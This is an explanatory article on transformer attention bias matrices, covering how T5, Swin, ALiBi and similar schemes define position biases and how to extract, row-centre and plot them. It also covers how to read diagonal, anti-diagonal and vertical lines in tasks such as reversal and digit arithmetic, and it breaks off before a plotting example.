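# Plotting attention bias matrices to see what each attention head has learned about position

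## Attention heads, cross-attention and position biases

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence or the digits of a sum, by repeatedly mixing information between positions. It does this through attention, in which each position takes in a weighted average of what other positions hold. The network computes new weights for every input. Some transformers also use an attention bias matrix to compute these weights. This is a table of numbers that usually depends only on where the positions are in the sequence. Each attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head can have its own matrix. Researchers plot these matrices as colour maps to see what each head has learned about position.

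### From queries and keys to weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and its standard form of attention. Every position i that attends has a query vector q_i, and every position j that it can attend to has a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j. A head produces these vectors by multiplying the network's current representation of each position by learned matrices. The original model had eight heads in each attention layer, with queries and keys 64 numbers long.

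To measure how well a query and a key match, the head takes their dot product by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It then divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large inputs make the next step hard to train.

That next step is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into weights that sum to 1. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a query has three keys available, with scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their total is 11.11, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for this query is 0.67 times the first value vector plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third.

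A position bias enters just before softmax:

s_ij = q_i·k_j/√d + B_ij

Here i is the query position (the matrix row) and j is the key position (the column). The attention score s_ij is the sum of the content term q_i·k_j/√d and B_ij, the entry of the bias matrix B for that pair of positions. Applying softmax to each row of scores gives the attention weights.

Adding a bias row of 0, 0 and 2 to the scores of the same three keys changes the scores to 2, 1 and 2, and the weights to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The third key had the lowest weight and now ties for the highest, although no query or key vector has changed. Raising one score by 1 multiplies the ratio of that key's weight to any other key's by e. Only differences within a row affect the weights, since adding a constant to the whole row leaves the softmax output unchanged, as *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) points out.

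A bias of minus infinity gives a key a weight of exactly zero. Transformers use this to block certain positions, and a table of such zeros and minus infinities is called a mask. *FlashBias* (2025), a paper on computing biased attention quickly, notes that a bias is usually dense with continuous values, while a mask is usually sparse and can only allow or block each query-key pair.

### Self-attention and cross-attention

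In self-attention, the queries and keys come from the same sequence, so the bias matrix for a sequence of n positions is an n × n square. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. The model of Vaswani and colleagues uses both. Its encoder processes the input sequence with self-attention. Its decoder generates the output sequence one element at a time, using self-attention over the elements generated so far (a mask blocks later positions) and cross-attention over the encoder's output. In translation, cross-attention connects each word of the new sentence to the words of the original.

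A cross-attention bias matrix has one row per output position and one column per input position, so it need not be square. In *From Interpolation to Extrapolation* (Duan, Shi and Xu, 2023), a study of transformers that learn arithmetic, the matrices for addition are rectangular because the two operands make the input twice as long as the answer.

### Why a model needs position information

The content term depends on i and j only through the vectors at those positions. If two words trade places and their vectors stay the same, their scores move with them. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes this as Attn(PX) = P Attn(X), where X is the list of input vectors and P is any reordering, so shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way and changes nothing else. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, give the example of "the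 cat chases the dog", which such a model cannot tell apart from an unordered collection of the same five words. In cross-attention, with no position information anywhere, shuffling the input sequence would not change the output at all, because a weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The mask in a decoder's self-attention provides a little information about order because it separates earlier positions from later ones, but Li notes that it gives no fine measure of distance.

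Vaswani and colleagues handled position at the input by adding a second vector to each word's vector. This second vector encodes the word's position using sines and cosines of different frequencies. (They also tried learned position vectors, with nearly identical results.) This works, but it mixes position with content. In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) expanded the first layer's dot product for inputs of the form "word plus position" and got four terms: word with word, word with position, position with word, and position with position. When they plotted these terms for BERT, a widely used language model, the two mixed terms looked nearly uniform, so that layer showed little sign of a link between particular words and particular positions. The position-with-position term resembles a bias matrix, but seeing it requires separating it from the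 other terms, and in later layers the word and position information has already been mixed.

A bias matrix keeps position information outside the dot product, and the network applies its values directly to the attention scores. Dufter and colleagues observe that position vectors usually enter the network once, at the bottom, and reach higher layers only indirectly, while methods that modify the scores typically act in every layer and head. A bias also describes a pair of elements in the sequence, whereas a position vector describes only one. For this reason, *Power law attention biases for molecular transformers* (2025) favors biases for molecules, where atoms have distances between them but no natural numbering.

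Most current language models use neither method. In Li's survey of publicly documented models, most open models since 2022 use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The dot product itself then depends on relative position, and there is no table to plot. The T5 family of language models and BLOOM still use biases, and *FlashBias* lists image models and the protein-structure model AlphaFold as using them too.

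### Three ways to fill the matrix

The most flexible bias matrix has a separate learned parameter for every pair of positions. Dufter and colleagues illustrate this with a three-word sentence, which needs nine parameters. *An Attention Free Transformer* (2021) describes a design that drops the query-key dot product but keeps a learned T × T table of "pair-wise position biases" for sequences of length T. Such a table can hold any pattern, but it needs 262,144 entries to cover 512 positions and still has none for position 513.

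The bias matrix needs fewer parameters if it uses one number per relative distance, B_ij = b(j − i). This reduces Dufter and colleagues' nine parameters to five, and in general n² parameters to 2n − 1. Every pair with the same offset then has the same bias, wherever it occurs in the sequence.

T5, the text model introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), stores just 32 learned numbers per head, each covering a single offset or a range of offsets. *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023) gives the rule that T5's encoder uses to assign offsets to numbers. Half of the numbers are for keys at or before the query, and half are for keys after it. In each half, each distance below 8 has its own number. Longer distances are grouped into ranges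 that widen logarithmically, so distances 8 to 11 share one number, distances 64 to 90 share another, and all distances from 91 upwards share the last.

*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to images, in two dimensions. The model computes attention inside square windows of 7 × 7 image patches, so the bias matrix B has 49 rows and 49 columns, or 2,401 entries. The offset between two patches has a vertical and a horizontal part, each from −6 to 6, so a 13 × 13 table of 169 learned numbers is enough to fill the matrix. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.swin_transformer* initializes this table with random values close to zero, so any strong pattern in the finished table arose in training.

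The third option, ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases), involves no learning. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced it for language models. For a key at or before the query, the bias is −m(i − j), a penalty that grows in proportion to distance, with a slope m fixed before training. For eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. At a distance of 10, the steepest head subtracts 5 from the score, which cuts the key's relative weight to less than one per cent of what it would have been. The shallowest head subtracts 0.04, which has little effect. Press and colleagues first tried trainable slopes, but those models performed less well on texts longer than those in training. Because the slopes are fixed, a plot of an ALiBi matrix accurately shows the designers' formula but nothing the heads have learned about position.

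The schemes also differ in how much heads and layers have in common.

| Scheme | Numbers behind one matrix | Across heads | Across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free number per pair (*An Attention Free Transformer*) | T² learned | one table for all feature dimensions, which take the place of heads | separate |
| T5 (Raffel and colleagues) | 32 learned | separate | the same |
| Swin (Liu and colleagues) | 169 learned | separate | separate |
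| ALiBi (Press and colleagues) | 1 fixed slope | separate | the same |

The number of different matrices to plot depends on whether layers share their biases. In T5, head 3 of the first layer and head 3 of the last layer have different query and key matrices but identical biases, so one plot covers both. The smallest Swin model has 12 attention layers with between 3 and 24 heads each, which makes 138 separate matrices. The architecture's name does not always indicate whether biases are shared. Battenberg, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Unbounded Length Generalization in Autoregressive Transformer-Based Text-to-Speech*, built a speech model on T5 but gave every layer its own biases.

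Distance-based schemes assume that i and j index positions in the same sequence. In cross-attention they index different sequences, so the standard relative bias has no predefined meaning. Duan and colleagues instead construct a full rectangular matrix for each head from the attention of an already trained model. They take it from the last decoder layer and use it in all layers.

### Bias, score and weight

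A colour map with query positions down the side and key positions along the bottom can show any of three easily confused matrices. The bias matrix B is part of the model and, when it depends only on position, is the same for every input. The attention scores include the content term, so they are specific to one input. The attention weights are also specific to one input, and the head uses them to average the value vectors.

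The bias row from the earlier example, applied to two inputs, shows how far apart these can be:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, both inputs | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Content term, input A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score, input A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight, input A | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Content term, input B | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Score, input B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight, input B | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

In a plot of the bias, key 3 would be the one bright cell. On input B, however, most of the attention goes to key 2 because the content term outweighs the bias. The bias still raises the attention on key 3, which would be about 0.04 without it.

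The distinction is hard to follow in the literature because authors use the words differently. Battenberg and colleagues give separate formulas for scores and weights, in the sense used here. Dufter and colleagues use "attention matrix" for the numbers before softmax, and Duan and colleagues call those numbers "attention weights". If a caption is unclear, the colour bar often helps, because weights lie between 0 and 1 and each row sums to 1, whereas scores and biases can be negative and have any total.

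Other biases change with the input. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026), a study of image models, computes a single number for each key from the input and adds it to that key's whole column. A plot shows the bias for only one image, so a reader would have to look at plots for many images before treating a pattern as a property of the model.

Even a purely positional bias may not contain everything a head has learned about position. *Attention Needs to Focus*, a 2026 paper, plots the learned position biases for every layer and head of its language models. It found effective values out to a distance of roughly 100 tokens (the words or word pieces a model reads), but only within 20 tokens when the models also had rotary encoding or ALiBi, both of which already favour nearby positions.

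*Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) took the T5-style biases of a model trained to turn commands into sequences of actions and applied softmax to each head's biases alone. This gives the distribution of attention over distances that the head would produce if all keys matched the query equally well. Several heads concentrated on nearby positions, while some had large values for distant ones. A bias plot is meant to show, for each query position, which key positions a head would attend to and how strongly if content made no difference.

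## Choosing and preparing the matrix to plot

Depending on the model, the matrix to plot can be a bias table stored in the model's parameters, a positional term computed from its weights, or an average of its attention scores over many inputs. A stored table is exact, but only some architectures have one. Averaging works for any transformer, including its cross-attention layers, but it can mix position with content. All three need some preparation, mainly because part of a raw matrix has no effect on the softmax output.

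### Reading a table from the parameters

If a model stores one number per distance, the researcher has to unpack these numbers into a full matrix, where cell (i, j) holds the number for the offset j − i between query position i and key position j.

For 128 positions, T5's unpacked matrix has 16,384 cells but at most 32 different values. The lookup would produce diagonal stripes even if the table held random numbers. Training determines only how the value changes with distance, which a line graph shows just as well. The full matrix is mainly useful for comparing T5 with models that can learn other shapes.

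T5's grouping of distances also affects the plot. Distances 64 to 90 share one number, so they form a flat band 27 cells wide. The model has to treat these distances alike, so the band is not evidence that the head learned to do so. In *A Simple and Effective Positional Encoding for Transformers*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2021) tested DIET-REL, a version of T5's scheme in which every distance has its own number.

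The sign of the offset is easy to get wrong because Ke and colleagues index the table by j − i, while Chen and colleagues use i − j. Confusing the two flips the plot, so a head that favours the previous position seems to favour the next one. A decoder's self-attention provides a simple check, since the blocked cells should be at the upper right when the first query is in the top row and the first key is in the left column.

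Some entries may never have affected the model during training, because they belong to distances longer than any training sequence or to pairs that a mask always blocks. These entries stay near their random starting values, so they are best left out of the plot.

### Computing a positional term from the weights

Other models have no stored table, but their weights still determine a matrix that depends only on position. The cleanest cases are architectures that keep position and content apart by design. In TUPE (Transformer with Untied Positional Encoding), the model of Ke and colleagues, the input consists of word vectors alone, and each position i has a separate vector p_i that enters only in the attention layers. The score is

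s_ij = (x_i W^Q)·(x_j W^K)/√(2d) + (p_i U^Q)·(p_j U^K)/√(2d)

Here x_i is the current representation of position i, and W^Q, W^K, U^Q and U^K are learned matrices. The second term is the bias matrix. One version of the model, TUPE-R, also adds a T5-style number b(j − i), so a plot for that version should show the sum of the second term and b(j − i). The position vectors go through layer normalisation (which rescales each vector to a standard size) before the multiplication, so anyone recomputing the second term has to include that step.

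TUPE's layers share U^Q and U^K, so a model with twelve layers and twelve heads per layer needs only twelve plots, one for each head. Ke and colleagues found five main patterns among the twelve heads: attending globally, broadly, locally, to previous positions and to next positions. All five developed from random starting values.

DIET-ABS, Chen and colleagues' other design, gives each head two learned tables of position vectors, P_Q for queries and P_K for keys, and adds the product P_Q P_K^T to the scores. This formula does not require the matrix to depend on distance, but most of the plotted heads show a pattern that shifts with the query, much as a distance table would produce. These stripes are more informative than T5's because the model could have learned something else. The exception is position 0, which holds BERT's start token [CLS] and usually has a separate pattern that a distance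 table cannot represent.

DIET-ABS has a third term, which depends on which segment each of the two positions is in (for example, the first or second of two sentences). In inputs of 32 tokens whose second segment starts at position 16, this term appears as rectangular blocks. A plot of P_Q P_K^T alone omits it, even though it also doesn't depend on the words.

In models that add position vectors to the word vectors at the input, researchers can still compute the position-with-position part of the score by passing the position vectors alone through a head's query and key matrices. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, did this for five small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and for the language model GPT-2 Small. Layer normalisation divides each vector by a number that depends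 on the word as well as the position, so they replaced that number with its average over about 240,000 tokens for the small models and 400,000 for GPT-2. This made the step linear, which let the position vectors go through it on their own.

The matrix for one of their heads has values of about 2 where the distance between query and key is even and about −1.5 where it is odd. The model had learned a task that interleaves several majority counts in one sequence, and attending at even distances helps to solve it. The strength of this pattern depends on whether the values already include the model's scaling. If they do, the gap of 3.5 multiplies a key's relative weight by 33. If the model still has to divide the product by √64 = 8, the gap shrinks to 0.44 and the factor to 1.5. A computed term should therefore include the model's own scaling.

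In the first layer, such a matrix omits the two mixed terms between words and positions. In later layers, it also omits any position information that earlier layers have transformed. Huang and colleagues checked some of these transformations in GPT-2, those through the value matrices, and found their products generally close to zero.

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, approximated each key in GPT-2 Small's first layer as the sum of a positional part and a content part, and kept the full query, including its word. The attention weight is then proportional to a positional factor times a content factor. Gibson plotted the positional factor, normalised to sum to 1, and found three types of head: some spread attention broadly with a slow decay, some focus on nearby positions, and some are nearly uniform. These profiles depended only weakly on the word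 at the query position. For the six heads he analysed, the approximation typically placed about 5 per cent of the attention on different positions from the real model.

A shortcut is to skip the query and key matrices and plot the dot products of the position vectors with each other, as *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2021) does for several language models. This gives one plot per model, so it does not show how the heads differ. The plot is also symmetric, so it cannot distinguish attention to the previous position from attention to the next.

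Models with rotary encoding have no position-only matrix to compute, because the effect of distance depends on the vectors being rotated. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) instead derives one number per head, ρ, from the weights by comparing the size of the position-dependent part of the query-key product with the size of the part that does not depend on position. A head with ρ = 0 cannot respond to distance over the range examined, while one with a high ρ can, though it may still ignore position on a given input.

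### Averaging scores over many inputs

Neither of these approaches works well in ordinary cross-attention, because there is usually no bias table and the keys come from the encoder's output, where position and content are already mixed. The remaining option is to run the model on many inputs and average the results, as Duan and colleagues did with the pre-softmax scores of a random subset of their training examples.

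The average score in cell (i, j) is the positional bias, if there is one, plus the average content term. Averaging removes the effect of content only if the average content term is the same for every key in a row, which is often not true of real data. For example, in addition problems written like 0123+0748, the plus sign is always at position 5. If a head gives every plus sign a score of 3 and everything else a score of 0, regardless of position, the averaged matrix will have a vertical line of value 3 at position 5, exactly as if the head had learned to attend to that position. If half of the problems had the plus sign at position 4 and half at position 6, the same head would produce two lines of value 1.5.

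The plot therefore depends on the choice of inputs. Inputs that resemble the training data show how the head behaves in normal use, including patterns that come from the layout of the data. To isolate the effect of position, the researcher has to vary which content appears at each position. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) describes a systematic method that divides the input into blocks, rearranges them, and measures how similar the average attention to each block position remains. The attention stays in place if the head responds to position and moves with the blocks if it responds to content.

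A simpler check is to look at the spread of the attention weights as well as their average. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) defines attention variability as the mean absolute deviation of the attention weights across inputs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. High variability suggests a head that depends on content, in which case the average pattern may not resemble the pattern for any individual input. Low variability suggests a positional head, but the head that attends to plus signs would also have low variability if the plus sign were always in the same position.

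*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) built averaged matrices for BERT and the related language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa. In RoBERTa, about 90 per cent of the matrices had a diagonal pattern, in which tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours. About 40 per cent of the heads put most of their weight on [CLS] or [SEP], the special tokens that mark the start of an input and the end of a sentence.

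They also tested whether the choice of text mattered. They replaced RoBERTa's attention with the averages, computed once from each task's own training texts and once from an unrelated dataset, and compared the scores on five tasks. For the base-sized model, no score differed by more than 0.01. The two sets of matrices therefore worked about equally well in that model, though they may not look alike. Because all the texts were in English and opened with the same start token, the test could not reveal the effects of either feature.

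Hassid and colleagues averaged attention weights, whereas Duan and colleagues averaged scores, which gives different results. Suppose a query's scores for three keys are (4, 0, 0) on one input and (0, 0, 0) on another. The first key's weights are 0.96 and 0.33, which average 0.65. The average scores are (2, 0, 0), and softmax turns these into a weight of 0.79 for the first key. Average weights describe how the head distributed its attention, but average scores are better for comparing with a bias matrix because they are in the same units.

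### Constants that cancel within a row

Raw scores and biases contain something that never reaches the attention weights. Let r_i be any number, and add it to every score in row i. The new weight for key j is

e^(s_ij + r_i) / Σ_k e^(s_ik + r_i) = e^(r_i) e^(s_ij) / (e^(r_i) Σ_k e^(s_ik)) = e^(s_ij) / Σ_k e^(s_ik)

which is the old weight. Scores of (2, 0, 0) and (102, 100, 100) both give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The constant can be different in every row.

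*Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) used this fact to identify a redundant parameter in many transformers. These models add a learned vector to every key (also called a "bias", but unrelated to the bias matrix). Its dot product with a given query is the same for all keys, so it adds a constant to that query's row. Replacing this vector with random numbers between −5 and 5 in a RoBERTa-based model that classifies the sentiment of sentences left accuracy at 96.4 per cent. Doing the same to the vector added to the queries reduced accuracy to 70.1 per cent.

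The query vector matters because its product with the keys differs from key to key. *Multi-Head Attention* points out that the query vector produces a term that depends only on the key, so the term is constant within each column. These column constants do not cancel. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* shows that adding b to a key's column multiplies that key's contribution by e^b for every query.

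Horizontal bands in a plot therefore carry no information, however bright they are. A matrix with the same value in every cell has no effect, whether that value is 0 or 50. TUPE, for example, treats [CLS] separately by filling its row of the positional matrix with one learned number and the rest of its column with another. The number in the row cannot affect the weights, so filling the row only removes any positional preference from it. The number in the column raises or lowers the attention [CLS] receives from all other positions.

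The remedy is row-centring, which subtracts from each row its own mean. This is essential before averaging cells along diagonals or anti-diagonals, because these lines cross several rows and pick up a different constant from each. Consider a head whose bias is 1 on the main diagonal and 0 elsewhere, with constants of 0, 10 and 20 added to its three rows:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
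| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query 2 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Query 3 | 20 | 20 | 21 |

Each query gives its own position a weight of 0.58 and each of the others 0.21, so this is plainly a diagonal head. The averages along its diagonals suggest otherwise unless the rows are centred first:

| Offset j − i | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw values | 20 | 15 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Average after row-centring | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

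The raw averages seem to show a strong preference for earlier keys that does not exist. Vertical lines are less prone to this error. In a full matrix, every column contains one cell from each row, so the constants raise all column averages equally.

Averaging over inputs before centring is also safe if all inputs have the same length. Each input may add its own constant to each row, but these average to a single constant per row, which centring removes. If the inputs differ in length, cells in the same row are averaged over different sets of inputs, and centring no longer removes the constants.

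Row-centring a distance table makes its diagonals uneven. If the bias is minus the distance, the first row of a 3 × 3 matrix is (0, −1, −2), with a mean of −1, and the second is (−1, 0, −1), with a mean of −0.67. After centring, the main diagonal changes from 0, 0, 0 to 1, 0.67, 1. The attention weights don't change, but the plot now shows variation along the diagonal that comes only from the edges of the matrix. For a distance table, it is better to subtract a single number from the whole matrix, which keeps the diagonals constant.

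### Raw, centred, exponentiated or softmaxed

The same matrix can appear in four forms. Here is one row of a bias matrix in each of them:

| Form | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Row-centred | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −4.25 |
| Exponentiated after centring | 15.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.01 |
| Softmaxed | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.0007 |

Raw values are what the model stores or computes, so they are the right form for checking an extraction against the code, but row constants can hide everything else in the plot. Row-centred values keep all the differences within a row, including those between keys that the head avoids, and they are still in units of score. A reader can compare them directly with the content term and see that key 4 would need a content advantage of 7 to match key 1. Zero is just the row's average, so it shifts if the plot includes more keys.

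Exponentiating the matrix turns differences between biases into ratios. This matches how the bias acts, because the exponentiated bias multiplies each key's share of attention before normalisation, as the positional factor does in Gibson's analysis. The drawback is that large values dominate the plot and most others look like zero. The matrix should be centred before exponentiating, because a bias of 100 would otherwise become a number with 44 digits.

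Softmaxed values are the easiest to interpret, but they hide how strongly the bias suppresses a key. If key 4 had a bias of −12 instead of −2, its cell would look just as dark, although content could realistically overcome a bias of −2 and hardly ever one of −12. Softmaxed values also depend on the number of available keys. In a decoder's self-attention, the first row has one available key and the hundredth has a hundred, so a head with no positional preference has a weight of 1 in the first row and weights of 0.01 in the hundredth. Multiplying each row by its number of available keys removes this effect, so that every available key in a uniform row has the value 1.

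Huang and colleagues plotted the bias matrix of one head, from a small model that copies sequences without repeated symbols, both raw and after softmax. In the raw matrix, values are high at short distances and again at very long ones, and they drift somewhat along the diagonals. After softmax, about 0.8 of the weight goes to the immediately preceding position, wherever the query is in the sequence, so the drift hardly matters for attention. The softmaxed map cannot show whether the high values at long distances matter, because it covers windows of only 50 positions, which never contain such distances. Plotting the raw or row-centred matrix next to the softmaxed one makes such gaps visible.

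### Masked cells, padding and start tokens

A masked cell contains minus infinity, so the mean of its row is also minus infinity, and centring the row produces undefined values. Some programs store a very large negative number such as −10⁹ instead. The resulting error is harder to notice because the calculation runs but gives meaningless results. Marking masked cells as missing and computing row means over the remaining cells avoids both problems. Plotting the missing cells in a colour outside the scale, such as grey, lets readers distinguish pairs blocked by design from pairs to which the head learned to assign a low bias.

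In the matrices of Duan and colleagues, minus infinity marks cells where their method found no strong pattern, as well as cells masked by design. If every cell in a head's matrix would be minus infinity, they replace them all with zeros, since softmax is undefined for a row with no available keys.

Padding consists of dummy tokens that bring short inputs up to a common length. Hassid and colleagues left these out, so each cell's average covers only the inputs that had real tokens at both positions. Cells far from the start may therefore average only a few long inputs, and a count of inputs per cell shows which averages are unreliable. Leading zeros, as in 0123, do belong in the plot because the model processes them as ordinary digits.

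Varying lengths also blur anything tied to the end of an input. If sentences have between 10 and 30 tokens, the final [SEP] can fall in 21 different places, and a head that always attends to it appears as a faint band rather than a line. To prevent this, Hassid and colleagues moved [SEP] to the last position of every input, after the padding. In tasks with two sentences, they also fixed the separator between the sentences in the middle. This sharpens the averages but gives the model inputs in a slightly unusual layout. Using inputs of equal length avoids the problem.

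The start token needs separate treatment because it often attracts attention for reasons unrelated to its position. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) found many GPT-2 heads that put all their attention on the first token, and interprets this as a "null pattern" that appears when the input does not contain what the head responds to. In a plot, the start token's column can make everything else look uniform. Plotting that column separately and applying softmax again to the remaining keys shows how the head distributes the rest of its attention. The caption should give the start token's share, because a clear diagonal among the other keys means little if they receive only 2 per cent of the attention.

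### The steps in order

The following pseudocode lists these choices in order. Softmax comes last because it requires the row differences to be intact, and any averaging along lines must come after the row constants are removed.

```
for each head (once per group of layers that share biases):

    1. Get the matrix B, with queries in rows and keys in columns.
       stored table:       B[i, j] = table entry for (i, j),
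                           or for the distance range containing j - i
       position vectors:   B[i, j] = positional query i · positional key j,
                           with the model's normalisation and scaling
       neither:            B[i, j] = mean score over many inputs
                           of one length; repeat with content moved

    2. Mark as missing: masked cells, padding, distances never trained.
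       Set the start token's row and column aside.

    3. Remove constants.
       distance table:     subtract one number from the whole matrix
       anything else:      subtract from each row the mean of its
                           remaining cells; subtract the same number
                           from the start token's cell in that row

    4. If needed, average B along diagonals, anti-diagonals or columns.

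    5. Plot B from step 3, and next to it softmax(B) over the
       available keys. Show missing cells in grey.
       Record the source of B, the inputs and any cells left out.
```

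## Reading diagonal, anti-diagonal and vertical lines

The high values in a prepared bias matrix often fall along lines. Each type of line has an equation relating row i to column j, and solving it for j gives the input position that the head favours at output step i. Below, row i is the decoder position that produces the i-th output token. Both indices start at 1, and row 1 is at the top of the plot.

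| Line | Equation | Position favoured at step i | Task that calls for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | j − i = c | i + c | copying in order (c = 0) |
| Anti-diagonal | i + j = s | s − i | reversing n tokens (s = n + 1) |
| Vertical | j = p | p | using the token at position p at every step |

Along a diagonal, the favoured position moves one place to the right at each step. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained small encoder-decoder transformers on strings of a's and b's, some to copy the string, some to swap the two letters, and some to reverse the string. Copying and swapping call for the same diagonal because output i depends only on input i, so the line shows where a head gets its information but not what the model does with it.

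Along an anti-diagonal, the favoured position moves one place to the left at each step. Reversal needs the last input first, and so does arithmetic when the model writes the lowest digit of its answer first, as the models of Duan and colleagues do. For example, to add 1 to an n-digit number, their model needs input n − i + 1 at step i.

Unlike the copying diagonal, the anti-diagonal moves when the input length changes. It lies at i + j = 5 for four tokens and at i + j = 7 for six, so averaging over inputs of different lengths blurs it. The model also has to compute the length before it can find the right position. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Its program for reversal uses one head to compute the length and a second head, in the next layer, to select the opposite position. Transformers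 with two layers averaged 99.9 per cent accuracy on reversal, compared with 23.1 per cent for those with one layer.

One layer can be enough to reverse a sequence if the length never changes. UvA DL Notebooks' *Tutorial 6*, from a University of Amsterdam course, trains a model with one layer and one head to reverse sequences of exactly 16 digits, and it makes no errors in testing. Zavoral and colleagues' one-layer reversal models also worked within the range of lengths they had trained on, but failed on shorter and longer strings. Their copying and swapping models often worked on shorter strings. They suggest that reversal may generalise badly because the attention matrix it needs depends so heavily on length, though they had not yet tested reversal with two layers.

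A vertical line means that the head favours the same input position at every step. Multiplying a long number by a single digit requires such a line, because every step uses that digit. If the digit comes at the end of the input, the line also moves when the input gets longer.

### Two calculations by hand

In the problem 0123+0748, the first number occupies input positions 1 to 4, the plus sign position 5, and the second number positions 6 to 9. The answer is 0871, which the model writes as 1780. Step 1 adds the 3 at position 4 to the 8 at position 9. Step 2 adds the 2 at position 3 to the 4 at position 8, plus the carry. Step i needs positions 5 − i and 10 − i, which form two anti-diagonals, i + j = 5 (A in the grid) and i + j = 10 (B).

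```
input position      1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
input token         0  1  2  3  +  0  7  4  8

step 1, writes 1    .  .  .  A  .  .  .  .  B
step 2, writes 7    .  .  A  .  .  .  .  B  .
step 3, writes 8    .  A  .  .  .  .  B  .  .
step 4, writes 0    A  .  .  .  .  B  .  .  .
```

The grid does not account for the carry. At step 2, the model needs the carry from 3 + 8. It cannot get this from the 1 it has just written alone, because 0 + 1 would also have given a 1, but it can work it out from that 1 and the previous pair of digits together. If a head attended to that pair again, it would add cells at i + j = 6 and i + j = 11, immediately to the right of the two lines. The decoder could also pass the carry along through its self-attention, which the cross-attention plot would not show.

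In 0123*6, the single digit 6 is at position 6. The answer, 0738, is written in reverse as 8370. Step i multiplies the digit at position 5 − i by 6 and adds any carry. Reading the digit at position 5 − i gives an anti-diagonal (A), and reading the 6 at every step gives a vertical line (V).

```
input position      1  2  3  4  5  6
input token         0  1  2  3  *  6

step 1, writes 8    .  .  .  A  .  V
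step 2, writes 3    .  .  A  .  .  V
step 3, writes 7    .  A  .  .  .  V
step 4, writes 0    A  .  .  .  .  V
```

These grids show the attention required across the whole model, which can be split between heads in different ways. If one head contains both lines at equal strength, each favoured position gets at most half of the attention, and the head outputs the average of the two value vectors. That average could be enough for addition, since 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 have the same sum. In Duan and colleagues' trained models, separate heads attend to the two numbers in addition, while some multiplication heads combine an anti-diagonal with a vertical line.

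### Shifted lines, bands and blank matrices

The constant in the equation gives the line's location. A diagonal with c = −1 means the head favours the previous position, and one with c = 1 means it favours the next. Shifted lines can run past the edge of the matrix. With four inputs and c = 1, step 4 would need position 5, which does not exist, so the head has no favoured position in that row. In the addition example, the second line is five columns to the right of the first because the second number starts five positions later. With six-digit numbers, the lines would be at i + j = 7 and i + j = 14.

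Some regular patterns fit none of the three equations. In some experiments, Duan and colleagues interleaved the digits of the two numbers, which turns 0123+0748 into +00172438. The digits to add at step i are then at positions 10 − 2i and 11 − 2i, so the favoured pair moves two columns to the left at each step. Averaging along anti-diagonals would blur this pattern.

A band is a line several cells wide. Duan and colleagues also built some biases by hand. For tasks with one input number, they set the anti-diagonal and one cell on each side of it to zero and everything else to minus infinity. At step 2 of a four-digit problem, the head can then attend only to positions 2, 3 and 4, and the rest of the score determines how much attention each one gets. A band that appears through training is harder to interpret. The task may require neighbouring positions, perhaps for a carry, or the head may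 be imprecise. UvA DL Notebooks' reversal head also attends to positions next to the correct one, which the tutorial attributes to neighbouring positions having similar encodings. The model already makes no errors, so training does little to sharpen the line.

A head can be useful even if its matrix shows no line. It may choose keys by their content, for example by attending to the same letter wherever it occurs, and even uniform attention can help. *Thinking Like Transformers* trained models to sort sequences and found that removing one of their two layers barely affected accuracy, which stayed at 99.0 per cent. The attention in the remaining layer was fairly uniform. According to the paper, the head counts how often each symbol occurs, which is enough for sorting when there are few possible symbols.

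### How plotting conventions change the picture

Everything so far assumes that row 1 is at the top. This is the default in imshow, the function that Python's Matplotlib library provides for plotting matrices, but the setting `origin='lower'` puts row 1 at the bottom. Here is the matrix for reversing four tokens, plotted both ways:

```
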